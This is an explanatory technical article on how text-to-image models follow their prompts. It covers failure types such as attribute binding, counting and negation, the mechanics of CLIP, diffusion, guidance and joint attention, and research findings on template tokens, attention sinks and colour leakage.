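# Prompt adherence in text-to-image models: how text steers generated pictures, where it fails, and how the match is measured

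## What does it mean for a picture to follow its prompt?

A text-to-image model is a machine-learning system that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Researchers at the University of Toronto built the first modern one, alignDRAW, in 2015, and its pictures measured 32 by 32 pixels. OpenAI's DALL·E in 2021 and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion in 2022 made the technique widely known. People now make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

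Prompt adherence, also called faithfulness or text-image alignment, is how completely and correctly a generated picture shows what its prompt asked for. Unlike realism or beauty, it can't be judged from the picture alone. *Where, What, Why, and Importance* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes misalignments with the prompt from artifacts, which are visual flaws whatever the prompt was. Green eyes are a misalignment if the prompt specified blue ones, while misshapen eyes are an artifact. Annotators examined 30,096 images from four recent generators and drew a box around each defect they found. About 25.1% of the images had no defects, 35.5% had only artifacts, 16.3% had only misalignments and 23.1% had both. Misalignments therefore appeared in 39% of the images with artifacts and 39% of those without, so in this collection a picture free of artifacts was no more likely to match its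 prompt.

Raters easily confuse a picture's match to its prompt with its quality. For *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) gathered 23,226 human judgements of generated images, asking both whether each image matched the prompt and whether its objects were well formed. They needed only the first answer, and asked the second question to keep raters' opinions of quality out of it. The raters in *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) instead gave a single score from 1 to 5 for overall quality, which covers sharpness, composition and appeal as well as the match to the prompt. An attractive picture with the wrong number of dogs could get the same score as a dull one with the right number, so such scores reveal little about adherence. *FLUX-Reason-6M & PRISM-Bench* (2025) scores alignment and aesthetics separately, and the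 scoring instructions in *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) restrict the judge to semantic content (objects, attributes, actions and relationships).

A picture can also match the prompt and still disappoint the person who typed it. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a hiker who wants an icon for her club's app and types "an app icon for hiking". A pair of boots would fully satisfy the prompt, but she prefers a mountain. The paper aims to find the prompt whose pictures best match the user's underlying intent, whereas prompt adherence concerns only whether a picture fits the prompt it was given. The system has the user choose between example pictures and writes those choices into a fuller prompt. In a study with 128 people, this raised perceived alignment by 19.8%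 over ordinary prompting. Because the technique changes the prompt and not the generator, the gain doesn't show that the generator followed its instructions more closely.

### What a prompt fixes and what it leaves open

The prompt "a black dog and a brown cat" specifies two animals and the colour of each, but leaves open their breeds and poses, the place, the light, the viewpoint, and whether the result is a photograph or a painting. A photograph of a black Labrador asleep beside a brown kitten and a watercolour of the pair on a rooftop are equally faithful. When OpenAI introduced DALL·E, it similarly noted that a single caption generally corresponds to "an infinitude of plausible images". *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (2022) gives the example "A robot and its pet in a tree", which leaves open the kind of pet, the perspective and the visual style. Since there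 is no single correct picture to compare a generated one with, whoever checks it has to test it against each condition in the text.

Researchers disagree about whether objects absent from the prompt count as errors. Zhang and colleagues list them among the misalignments. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation*, used the opposite rule to filter training images at ByteDance. They accept a cat on a sofa for the prompt "cat", and any style, lighting or framing that the prompt left unspecified, but a yellow hat counts against the image if the prompt specified a red one. Their rule suits an open-ended prompt better, since almost every picture contains something its prompt did not mention. It needs an exception for stated numbers, because a third cat contradicts a prompt for two cats, an example from Zhang and colleagues. The choice of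 rule matters when comparing published figures, since the 39% above could only stay the same or fall under ByteDance's rule.

Other wording in a prompt specifies nothing that anyone could check. *FiRe* (2026) applied published ratings of how concrete words are to DPG-Bench, a set of 1,065 long test prompts, and found that 554 of them contain expressions that are hard to verify from an image. FiRe's method for correcting pictures drops most of these expressions before checking, which keeps the checks reliable but leaves that part of the prompt unexamined. PRISM-Bench, by contrast, scores whether a picture conveys a requested mood. Neither approach is obviously right, though a mood is clearly less suited to a yes-or-no verdict than the colour of a dog.

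### Atoms and whole prompts

To check a picture systematically, researchers split its prompt into atoms, each of which is a single object, attribute, count or relation. Kamath and colleagues use the prompt "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows", which has seven atoms: *four*, *white*, *bicycles*, *in front of*, *three*, *plastic* and *cows*. They do not count "a" or "and", so "a black dog and a brown cat" has four.

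An atom can specify which object has a property. If the prompt asks for a black dog and a brown cat, a picture of a brown dog and a black cat gets only two of the four atoms right, because both animals are present but their colors are swapped. A word-by-word check would still pass the picture, since it contains a dog, a cat, something black and something brown. Giving each property to the object the prompt assigns it to is called attribute binding.

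Splitting the prompt into atoms allows two scores. Atom-level accuracy is the share of atoms that pictures get right, and prompt-level accuracy is the share of pictures that get every atom right. Suppose a picture shows four white bicycles in front of four plastic cows, and only the number of cows is wrong. The picture gets six of the prompt's seven atoms right, or 86%, but fails at the prompt level.

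The two scores can differ widely, because a model can get most atoms right and still make at least one mistake on most prompts that combine many of them. On GenEval 2, a benchmark of 800 fixed test prompts with three to ten atoms each, the best human-judged result came from Qwen-Image, an open model from Alibaba, using prompts that a language model had expanded. It got 85.3% of atoms right but only 35.8% of prompts. Most of that gap arises because the chance of getting every atom right shrinks as the number of atoms grows. If each atom had an independent 85.3% chance of being right, a seven-atom prompt would be fully correct about 33% of the time (0.853 to the seventh power), and the average over the benchmark's mix of prompt lengths would be about 38%. This estimate is close to the observed figure, even though real atoms vary in difficulty and are not independent.

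### Kinds of failure

The table gives a plain example of each main way in which a picture can depart from its prompt.

| Failure | Prompt | What the picture shows |
|---|---|---|
| Missing object (object neglect) | a black dog and a brown cat | a black dog and no cat |
| Swapped attribute | a black dog and a brown cat | a brown dog and a black cat |
| Leaked attribute (attribute leakage) | a black dog and a brown cat | a black dog and a black cat |
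| Wrong count | four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows | five white bicycles in front of three plastic cows |
| Wrong position | four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows | the bicycles behind the cows |
| Reversed roles | a dog chasing a cat | a cat chasing a dog |
| Ignored negation | a street with no cars | a street with cars |
| Garbled lettering | a shop sign that reads "OPEN" | a sign that reads "OPNE" |

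Published lists overlap heavily with this one. *One Rewrite to Fix Them All?* (2026), which repairs prompts according to what went wrong, lists missing objects, wrong counts, attributes, relations and actions, illegible text, and mismatched style. It has no separate entry for reversed roles, which would fall under wrong relations or wrong actions. The reversed chase, like the swapped colours, is easy to miss because the dog, the cat and the chasing are all there, and the mistake shows only when you check who is chasing whom. Negation poses a different problem because the prompt names cars in order to exclude them. *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (2025) reports that models often ignore the "no" and show the forbidden thing.

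Some of these failures are much more common than others. For *FineGRAIN*, Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts to provoke 27 kinds of failure and had people judge the output of five open models released in 2023 and 2024. Four of the models put colours on the right objects for more than 90% of the colour prompts. None of the five got any counting prompt right, and each followed between 18% and 46% of the negation prompts. The prompts were deliberately hard and the models are now old, so these rates describe past models and are a poor guide to ordinary use.

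Bad lettering can be a failure of adherence or of image quality. Zhang and colleagues class garbled text as an artifact, but in one of their worked examples, a musician holding a sign, they mark the sign as misaligned because it lacks the requested phrase. This division seems sensible, since garbled text fails to follow the prompt only where the prompt specified the words, and is otherwise a visual flaw, as on a shopfront in the background. Models' lettering has also changed quickly. *ImagenWorld* (2026) still found unreadable or corrupted text across nearly all text-heavy image types, whereas The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*, on the April 2026 launch of ChatGPT Images 2.0, gives that model's text accuracy as about 99%.

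### Tokens, embeddings and diffusion

A prompt has to become numbers before an image model can use it. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token then gets an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. A network called the text encoder refines these lists so that each one also reflects other words in the prompt, then passes them to the image generator. Common text encoders are CLIP, Google's T5 and full language models. Encoders limit the length of the prompt. The CLIP encoder in Stable Diffusion 3, for example, takes 77 tokens and drops the rest.

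CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI trained to give matching pictures and captions similar embeddings. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, first tried to make a network predict the exact words of a caption and found this slow to train. They switched to an easier task, which is to work out which caption belongs to which picture. The training data were 400 million image–text pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768. For every picture i and caption j in a batch, the program computes the cosine similarity s(i, j) of their embeddings, a measure of how nearly the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It then converts the similarities into probabilities:

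p(caption j given picture i) = exp(s(i, j)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k)/τ)

The sum runs over all captions in the batch, and τ is a learned constant that controls how sharply the formula favours the best match. Training raises the probability of the true caption for each picture and of the true picture for each caption. Image generators use the trained text encoder.

A vision-language model also handles both pictures and text, but its output is text. Given a generated picture and the question "How many dogs are in this image?", it outputs a number. Many automatic scoring methods therefore rely on such models.

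Most open image generators are diffusion models, which learn to make pictures by learning to remove noise. In training, a program takes a captioned picture x and mixes it with random noise ε:

xₜ = aₜ·x + bₜ·ε

As the noise level t rises, aₜ shrinks and bₜ grows, until hardly anything of the picture remains. The network receives xₜ, the noise level and the embedded caption, and estimates the noise. When the picture is nearly gone, the caption is the best clue to what was in it, so using the text reduces the network's error. However, the training error covers the image as a whole and has no separate term for the number of cows.

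Generation runs the process in reverse. The program starts from pure noise and typically takes a few dozen steps. At each step, the network estimates how much noise to remove, and the program removes part of it. The rough layout emerges early and fine detail late. The prompt's embeddings influence every step through attention and guidance. The starting noise determines much of what the prompt leaves open, so the same prompt with different starting noise produces a different dog. Most models work on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end. Many recent models, called diffusion transformers, split that compressed version into image tokens and process them with a transformer, the type of network used in language models.

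Some systems instead produce image tokens one after another, as a language model produces words, and others combine the two approaches. Some companies do not disclose their design. The Next Web reported that OpenAI declined to say which kind ChatGPT Images 2.0 is, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the training data without naming an architecture.

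## How do the words of a prompt shape the picture?

Attention gives each part of the unfinished picture information from the text, and guidance amplifies the text's effect at every denoising step. Both are easiest to understand in the original Stable Diffusion. Newer models work on the same principle, but most of their components are different.

### From words to embeddings

The prompt "a black dog and a brown cat" becomes seven tokens, one for each word. The software adds a marker at the start and another at the end, then fills the unused places with padding so that every prompt has the same length. CLIP, Stable Diffusion's text encoder, has 77 places. The two markers leave 75 for the prompt, which is very roughly 50 to 60 English words.

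Short prompts fit within CLIP's token limit, but long prompts are common in testing. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, counted an average of 82 tokens per prompt in DPG-Bench. CLIP's count would differ a little, but a model that relied on CLIP alone would miss the end of many of these prompts.

*Object-Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generation* (Trusca, Nuyts and colleagues, 2024) describes CLIP's output as an embedding for each word, one for the whole sentence, and others for the padding. CLIP processes text from left to right, so if "black", "dog" and "brown" come before "cat" in a prompt, the embedding of "cat" can reflect all three, but the embedding of "dog" cannot reflect any word after it. Stable Diffusion's developers used a pretrained CLIP and kept its weights frozen while they trained the image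 network, so the image network cannot use any information about the prompt that is missing from CLIP's output.

### Cross-attention

The image network in Stable Diffusion is a U-Net, which processes the compressed picture at several resolutions. At the finest of these, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels is a grid of 64 by 64 patches. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, connected the patches to the text with cross-attention layers, which compute:

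Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

- Q contains one query for each image patch. The network gets it by multiplying the patch's current representation by a learned matrix.
- K contains one key for each text token, which is the token's embedding multiplied by a second learned matrix.
- V contains one value for each text token, from a third learned matrix. The value is the information that a patch receives from that token.
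- QKᵀ multiplies every query by every key (the ᵀ means that K is transposed so that the multiplication works). The result is one score for each pair of patch and token.
- d is the number of entries in each query and key. Longer lists tend to give larger scores, and dividing by √d keeps them in a moderate range.
- The softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the total for that patch. Each patch then has a set of positive weights that add up to 1.

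Suppose a patch where the cat is forming has the scores below, already divided by √d. The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out "a", "and", the markers, and the padding.

| Token | Score | Exponential of score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| black | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.19 |
| dog | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| brown | 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.23 |
| cat | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.51 |

The layer adds up the four value vectors in these proportions and passes the sum to the patch. "Cat" has a clearly larger weight than "dog", but the two colours have nearly equal weights. The ratio between two weights depends only on the difference between their scores, so a score 0.2 higher gives "brown" just 1.2 times the weight of "black". Ten times the weight would require a difference of about 2.3. Since an exponential is never zero, every token contributes at least a little to every patch.

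A near tie in one layer doesn't settle the cat's colour, because the U-Net has many cross-attention layers. Each is divided into parallel heads with their own matrices, and the patches also exchange information between these layers. Still, nothing in the formula restricts "brown" to the cat, which is partly why colours end up on the wrong object. Training only reduces the error in the estimated noise, so it doesn't directly reward the right pairing either.

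### Denoising, guidance and decoding

The network repeats these calculations at each denoising step. The text embeddings stay the same, but the queries change as the picture emerges from the noise. According to *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026), the network's estimate of the finished picture at the first step already contains the overall layout, the dominant colours and the placement of objects.

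Attention on its own usually gives weak adherence. Without guidance, models tend to produce pictures only loosely related to their prompts, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026). The standard remedy comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training, the program deletes the caption (a class label in their experiments) from a random share of the examples, so that one network learns to denoise both with and without it. Ho and Salimans found that a share of 10% or 20% worked about equally well and that 50% was worse. During generation, the network runs twice at each step, once with the prompt c and once with an empty prompt ∅, and the program combines the two predictions:

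guided prediction = ε(xₜ, ∅) + w·[ε(xₜ, c) − ε(xₜ, ∅)]

Here xₜ is the noisy picture and ε is the network's estimate of the noise. The term in square brackets is the difference that the prompt makes, and w sets how strongly to apply it. At w = 0 the prompt has no effect, at w = 1 the result is the ordinary prediction with the prompt, and higher values exaggerate the difference. If one entry of the estimate is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, then w = 5 gives 0.2 + 5 × 0.3 = 1.7, well outside both. (Ho and Salimans use a w that is lower by one, so their 0 is 1 here.)

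Raising w makes pictures more recognisable and less varied. Ho and Salimans tested this on small pictures of the object categories in ImageNet, a standard image collection. As w increased from 1 to 5, the Inception score, which is higher when a classifier can identify the contents with high confidence, rose from about 54 to 260. The FID, which measures how far the generated pictures as a group differ from real ones, improved from 1.8 to 1.55 at w = 1.1 and then worsened to 26. Strongly guided samples also had saturated colours.

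Peng and Ma (2026), in *Classifier-Free Guidance in Flow Matching*, ran a similar test with 5,000 real captions, generating the pictures with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The CLIP score in the table below is the similarity between the CLIP embeddings of picture and caption, a rough measure of adherence. ImageReward is a model trained to predict human preferences.

| w | CLIP score (higher is better) | ImageReward (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) | Colour saturation |
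|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.317 | 0.65 | 26.9 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.319 | 0.71 | 29.2 | 0.41 |
| 7 | 0.315 | 0.43 | 31.4 | 0.49 |
| 9 | 0.305 | −0.03 | 40.8 | 0.56 |

The match to the caption improved slightly as guidance strength rose to w = 5, then declined. These runs used only 10 evaluations per picture, far fewer than usual, so the best value could be different in longer runs. The decline seems to come from overshooting. When Peng and Ma capped how far guidance could push the estimate of the finished picture, the CLIP score at a nominal w of 9 rose to 0.318 and saturation fell to 0.23.

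Peng and Ma also used a toy problem to show how guidance reduces variety. The "pictures" were points in eight clusters around a circle, and the "prompt" asked for any of three neighbouring clusters, all equally likely. At w = 1, each of the three got about a third of the samples. At w = 3, the middle cluster got 69%, because its points are the hardest to confuse with those in clusters outside the prompt. By the same logic, strong guidance on a prompt for a dog should favour the most easily recognised dogs over unusual ones that fit the prompt just as well.

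No single guidance strength w suits every prompt. Zhang and Li (2025), in *Prompt-aware classifier free guidance for diffusion models*, report that a fixed value can give oversaturated pictures for some prompts and pictures that match the prompt poorly for others. They trained a small network to choose w from the prompt. Some models, including schnell, the fast version of FLUX.1, don't require a choice of w because their developers trained them to imitate guided predictions at a fixed strength.

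The formula also shows a limit of guidance, which amplifies the effect of the whole prompt and cannot separately strengthen a word that has had too little effect. If the prompt makes the cat a mixture of black and brown, a higher w amplifies that mixture.

Users can change what guidance steers away from by replacing the empty prompt with a "negative prompt". *Adversarial Learning of Classifier-Free Guidance Schedules* (2026) used a fixed list of faults, such as "blurry" and "poorly drawn", and found that it gave better pictures than an empty prompt.

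The decoder runs after the last step. In the design of Rombach and colleagues, it works in a single pass and receives no text, so it can sharpen a cat's fur but can't use the prompt to add a missing cat.

### From cross-attention to joint attention

In cross-attention, information flows only from the text to the image patches, so the text embeddings do not change. In 2024, Stable Diffusion 3 replaced the U-Net with a diffusion transformer and cross-attention with joint attention, in which text tokens and image tokens form one sequence. The FLUX models and Qwen-Image later adopted the same design. For a picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels, the sequence in FLUX.1 has 512 positions for text, followed by 4,096 image tokens in a 64 by 64 grid.

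The attention formula is the same, except that every token now has a query, a key and a value. Image and text tokens can both attend to tokens of either kind. Each image token's attention weights add up to 1 across the whole sequence, so the more weight it gives to other parts of the image, the less it gives to the prompt. The text tokens also change from one transformer block to the next as they take in information from the image.

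*Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (Ge, Gandikota and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this second effect in picture editing with FLUX.2. The user supplies a reference picture and an instruction such as "draw a chair in this color", and the reference joins the same sequence as the text. The researchers saved the text tokens' representations partway through an edit and inserted them into a new run with an empty prompt and no reference picture. As judged by a vision-language model, the reference's colour reappeared in every colour test and its style in 92% of style tests, although the instructions had named neither. A person's exact identity never carried over. The text tokens had picked up what words can easily describe, while facial identity passed directly from the reference's image tokens to those of the new picture.

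*SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) describes two routes by which FLUX.1 receives the prompt. T5 supplies an embedding for each token, and these embeddings join the sequence. CLIP supplies one pooled embedding of the whole prompt, which the network uses, together with the current noise level, to scale and shift the activity in its blocks. This second route conveys the general content of the prompt, but it is poorly suited to specifying which object should be brown, since it compresses the prompt into one list of numbers. CLIP's 77-token limit still applies, so the end of a long prompt affects the picture only through T5. FLUX.1's early "double-stream" blocks have separate weights for text and image tokens, and its later "single-stream" blocks use the same weights for both.

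Text encoders have changed along with the attention mechanism. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) added a second encoder to Stable Diffusion. Other developers used T5, a model trained only on text, and the newest open models use complete vision-language models as encoders.

| Model | Text encoder | How text reaches the image |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion (2022) | CLIP | Cross-attention in a U-Net |
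| DeepFloyd IF (2023) | T5-XXL | Cross-attention in a U-Net |
| SDXL (2023) | Two CLIP encoders | Cross-attention in a U-Net |
| Stable Diffusion 3 (2024) | CLIP and T5 | Joint attention |
| FLUX.1 (2024) | T5 for tokens, CLIP for the pooled embedding | Joint attention, plus adjustment of the blocks |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model | Joint attention |
| FLUX.2 (2025) | Mistral-3, a vision-language model | Joint attention |

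A language model can handle much longer prompts than CLIP and has learned from text far more varied than image captions. One drawback is that its developers trained it for conversation, so the image software wraps each prompt in a chat template before encoding it.

### Template tokens in Qwen-Image

Qwen-Image's template begins with a fixed instruction to describe an image in detail, including its colours, quantities and spatial relationships. The user's prompt comes next, followed by five tokens: a marker that closes the user's turn, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the word "assistant" and two line breaks. Once the encoder has run, the software discards the opening part but passes the five closing tokens to the image transformer along with the prompt. These tokens are the same for every picture, and a designer would have little reason to expect them to matter.

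Li and colleagues, at Nanjing University and Alibaba, found that template tokens receive most of the attention that image tokens give to text. They used GenEval, a set of 553 short test prompts about objects, counts, colours and positions. About a quarter of the image tokens' attention went to text, and 76% of that went to the five template tokens. The prompts averaged eight tokens, so each template token received about 6.4 times as much attention as a prompt token. On the long prompts of DPG-Bench, the template's share dropped to 29% because there were ten times as many prompt tokens, but the ratio per token rose to 7.2. In two other models with language-model encoders, the template's share on GenEval was 67% for Krea-2-Turbo and 92% for FLUX.2, which keeps 33 template tokens.

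High attention to a token doesn't necessarily mean the token matters. The softmax makes attention weights sum to 1 even when no token is useful, and transformers often put the surplus weight on tokens with little content, known as attention sinks. The researchers therefore tested what the template tokens contain and what effect they have.

They first examined the tokens coming out of the encoder. When they combined the prompt tokens from one request with the template tokens from another, the picture still showed what the first prompt asked for. They then averaged the template tokens from 100 prompts and used the average for 40 other prompts. The median similarity between the new pictures and the originals was 0.99, where 1 means identical in content. In a few cases the object or the count changed, sometimes drastically, but guidance mostly corrected this. So the template tokens carry very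 little information about the particular prompt when they enter the image transformer.

The results were different inside the transformer, where copying the heads that attend least to the prompt was what changed the subject of the picture. The researchers ran the prompts "An apple" and "A banana" side by side in Qwen-Image-2512, an updated version of the model with 1,440 attention heads spread over 60 blocks. They then copied the queries, keys and values of more and more heads from the banana run into the apple run. When they started with the heads that attend least to the prompt, the apple became a banana after they had copied only about 18% of the heads. Starting with the heads that attend most to the prompt failed to produce a banana, and the picture drifted towards a portrait of a person, which is what the model generates from an empty prompt. If image tokens learned what to depict by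 attending to the prompt throughout the network, copying those heads first should have produced the banana.

A second experiment traced how the template tokens get their information. The researchers stopped the template tokens from attending to the prompt in a growing number of blocks, and the apple still appeared. When they instead stopped the template tokens from attending to the image, doing so in the first block alone had little effect, but doing so in the first two blocks made the apple disappear. Li and colleagues conclude that the meaning of the prompt enters the image tokens in the first block and that the template tokens get it from the image in the second. Image tokens in later blocks can then get the object's identity from the template tokens, which work as a kind of shared memory.

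The heads' depth in the network also mattered. Of the roughly 270 heads that were enough to change the fruit, 89 were in the first ten blocks, 85 in the last ten and only 96 in the forty between. Copying just the early heads changed the apple cleanly into a banana, copying the middle ones did almost nothing, and copying the late ones gave a distorted banana. This suggests that the early blocks determine what the object is and the later blocks mostly carry that information forward.

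The apple's identity fairly clearly does not reside in the heads that attend heavily to the prompt. It is less clear that the template tokens hold it, because copying a head also copies what that head does with the image tokens. In the paper's appendix, the researchers copied everything belonging to the template tokens and left the image tokens alone. The apple quickly disappeared, but no banana took its place. When they copied only the prompt tokens, the apple stayed almost unchanged until nearly every block was included, and again no banana appeared. The template tokens are thus necessary for keeping the apple, but part of its identity must lie in the image tokens and the prompt tokens.

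The causal tests were also narrow. They used simple prompts with one object, and a version of the model that other developers had distilled to work in two steps, which the researchers ran for a single step from pure noise. In an ordinary run of 50 steps, the image tokens soon contain a recognisable apple, so the template tokens may matter less. Repeating the head-copying experiment on FLUX.2 and Krea-2-Turbo gave consistent results, so the finding isn't peculiar to one model. But because the prompts had only one object, the experiments do not show whether, in a prompt with two animals, the template tokens also record which is black and which is brown.

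In a test closer to normal use, Li and colleagues switched off selected heads during the last 80% of the steps and measured accuracy on GenEval. The intact model scored 76.1%. Accuracy was 75.5% without the 288 heads that attend most to the prompt, 69.6% without the 288 that attend most to the template, and 51.3% without 288 chosen at random. Attention to the prompt is therefore largely dispensable by this stage of a run. Since removing random heads lowered accuracy more than removing the template heads did, many of the heads that matter most must be doing something else, such as coordinating one part of the image with another. The test left the first fifth of the steps alone, so it doesn't show that the heads that attend most to the prompt are useless while the composition is taking shape.

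### Attention maps as explanations

Researchers often display attention weights as a map of which parts of the picture attended to a given word. Such a map is a reasonable guide to where the model is placing something. *CoCoNO* (2024) uses a common method for Stable Diffusion, which discards the weights for the marker at the start of the text, rescales the others, and averages them over all layers and heads on a 16-by-16 grid. In one of its examples, the maps for "cow" and "buffalo" correctly highlight the two animals.

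The results from Qwen-Image count against treating the map as an explanation, as if a bright area for "brown" over the cat were the reason that the cat is brown. A map restricted to the words of a GenEval prompt would leave out three quarters of the attention from the image to text. Averaging across heads would also mix those that preserve the object with those that researchers can remove with little loss. In joint attention, a token's content also changes as it passes through the network. Experiments by Ge and colleagues showed that a text token deep inside the network may contain information that came from an image, so attention to it isn't necessarily attention to the word.

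*Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (Wu and Summa, 2026) tested directly whether the most-attended tokens are needed, using Stable Diffusion 3, whose encoders use no chat template. At each step, the researchers blocked the token that received the most attention in each head. Across the GenEval prompts, doing this in one middle layer changed the CLIP score by −0.0005, which is indistinguishable from no change, and blocking the top five tokens changed it by +0.0011. The pictures did change, about six times more than when the researchers blocked the same number of tokens at random. The most-attended tokens therefore affected the picture but not how well it matched the prompt, at least as measured by the CLIP score, which is coarse.

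In *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed heavily attended positions from two models and measured how well the pictures still matched their prompts. In FLUX.1, attention gathers at a few structural positions, including the last text position before the image begins and the bottom-left corner of the picture. Removing three of these positions throughout generation lowered the GenEval score from 67.1 to 64.8, but the DPG-Bench score rose slightly, from 83.7 to 84.2. The effect was much larger in Infinity-2B, which generates image tokens in sequence from coarse to fine. Its most-attended token represents the whole picture at the coarsest scale, and removing that token from the start cut the GenEval score from 64.6 to 11.4.

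These findings do not contradict the account of Qwen-Image, because the models and the tokens differ. Heavily attended tokens were nearly dispensable in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, helped preserve the object in Qwen-Image, and were indispensable in Infinity-2B. Researchers could not have distinguished these cases by the amount of attention alone. To find out whether the word "brown" made the cat brown, a researcher has to block or replace that token, generate the picture again from the same starting noise, and see whether the colour changes.

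## Why do colours and materials land on the wrong object?

*Training-Free Structured Diffusion Guidance for Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2022) reports that Stable Diffusion, given the prompt "a brown bench in front of a white building", produced a white bench and a brown building. Researchers explain such mistakes in three ways. The text encoder may mix the two colours before the image network receives them. The image network may receive the right information but apply it to the wrong patches. Or the model may have learned from its training data to give certain objects certain colours regardless of the prompt. All three can be true of the same picture, so the most useful evidence comes from experiments that change only one part of the system.

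### The text encoder

CLIP learned by matching captions to pictures within a batch, and that task rarely requires knowing which colour goes with which object. Suppose one picture shows a black dog and a brown cat. Almost all the other 32,767 captions in the batch describe something else, so a network that detects only "dog", "cat", "black" and "brown" will still choose the right caption. The task would be harder if the batch also contained the caption "a brown dog and a black cat", but random batches from the internet hardly ever contain such a pair.

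Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, tested whether CLIP can make this distinction. They paired each computer-generated picture of two simple objects with a right and a wrong caption. CLIP's choice was the caption whose embedding was more similar to the picture's. They also tested diffusion models by adding noise to the picture, having the model remove it with each caption in turn, and counting the caption that gave the smaller error as the model's choice. Each task had 1,000 examples, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

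| Task | Example of the two captions | CLIP | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Imagen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which colour is present? | "a gray object" or "a red object" | 94% | 85% | 96% |
| Which colour is the sphere? | "a yellow sphere" or "a gray sphere" | 53% | 59% | 73% |
| Which object has which colour? | "a yellow sphere and a gray cube" or "a gray sphere and a yellow cube" | 54% | 85% | 100% |

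CLIP recognised the colours but did no better than chance at assigning them to objects. Imagen, a Google model with a T5 encoder, did much better. So did Stable Diffusion 1.4, which uses the text encoder from the same CLIP model. The two captions in the last row contain the same words, so Stable Diffusion could tell them apart only by using information in CLIP's output. CLIP's similarity score uses a single embedding of the whole caption, whereas Stable Diffusion receives a separate embedding for every token. The token embeddings therefore contain some information about which colour goes with which object, even though the similarity score doesn't reflect it.

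CLIP's text encoder often associates attributes with the wrong object. *Improving Compositional Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generative Models via Enhanced Text Embeddings* (Zarei, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) measured how much each word contributes to the embeddings of the others inside the encoder. In "a green bench and a red car", the embedding of "car" should take more from "red" than from "green". In CLIP's last layer, the second object took more from the wrong attribute in 66% of 780 colour prompts and 70% of 582 texture prompts. In LLaMA 3, a language model from Meta, the figures were 1.5% and 3.3%. LLaMA 3 processes text from left to right, as CLIP does, so reading direction can't be the whole cause of CLIP's errors. T5 also made fewer such errors than CLIP, even under a stricter test that counted errors on either object.

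Zarei and colleagues tried correcting the attention by stopping "car" from attending to "green" and strengthening the right pairs in CLIP's last three layers, but the colour score of the pictures improved by only about 3%. Changing the encoder's output directly worked far better. For each prompt, they collected pictures that matched it, froze the image network of Stable Diffusion 1.4, and adjusted the text embeddings until the network removed noise from those pictures as accurately as possible. They scored the results from 0 to 1 with BLIP-VQA, in which a vision-language model answers questions about each object and its property. The score rose from 0.36 to 0.75 for colour, from 0.43 to 0.73 for texture and from 0.36 to 0.59 for shape.

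The image network can evidently put colours and textures on the right objects when given suitable embeddings. This doesn't prove that CLIP's embeddings were at fault, because the researchers fitted the new ones to pictures of the scene they wanted, so these could also make up for weaknesses in the image network. The same procedure worked on a small version of DeepFloyd IF, which uses a T5 encoder. Its score for "a red book and a yellow vase" rose from 0.44 to 0.91.

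A simpler repair reveals more about what CLIP's output contains. Zarei and colleagues trained one linear map and applied it to each token's embedding separately. The map can't take the colour of "book" from a neighbouring token, yet it raised the colour score of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 0.38 to 0.48. Part of this gain may come from objects appearing more often, which the score also rewards. If that doesn't explain the whole gain, the embedding of "book" must already contain some information about its colour, in a form that the image network uses poorly.

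#### Padding tokens

Some of the mixing happens in tokens that correspond to no word. Stable Diffusion pads prompts with copies of CLIP's end marker. Each copy can attend to everything before it, so it ends up with a rough summary of the prompt. In *Magnet*, Zhuang, Hu and Gao (2024) swapped embeddings between prompts with and without a colour to find which tokens carry the colour into the picture. For "blue apple", they kept the embeddings of "blue" and "apple" but took the end marker and padding from the prompt "apple". The model drew a realistic apple that wasn't blue. A black sheep lost its colour in the same way. Other objects, including a green car and a red cat, kept their colour after the swap, so colour can also reach the picture through the object's own embedding.

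The result also depended on which part of the padding contained the colour information. With only the first third containing it, the car came out green and the cat red, but with only a later third, the car was pale green and the cat had no visible red. The colour information may therefore weaken along the sequence.

For a prompt with a bird and a car, Zhuang and colleagues found that the attention maps of the two words did not overlap, but those of the padding tokens clearly did. This could explain attribute leakage, since patches of both objects would draw on tokens that contain both colours. However, the evidence from the overlap is only correlational, and the exchange experiments cover a handful of examples from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

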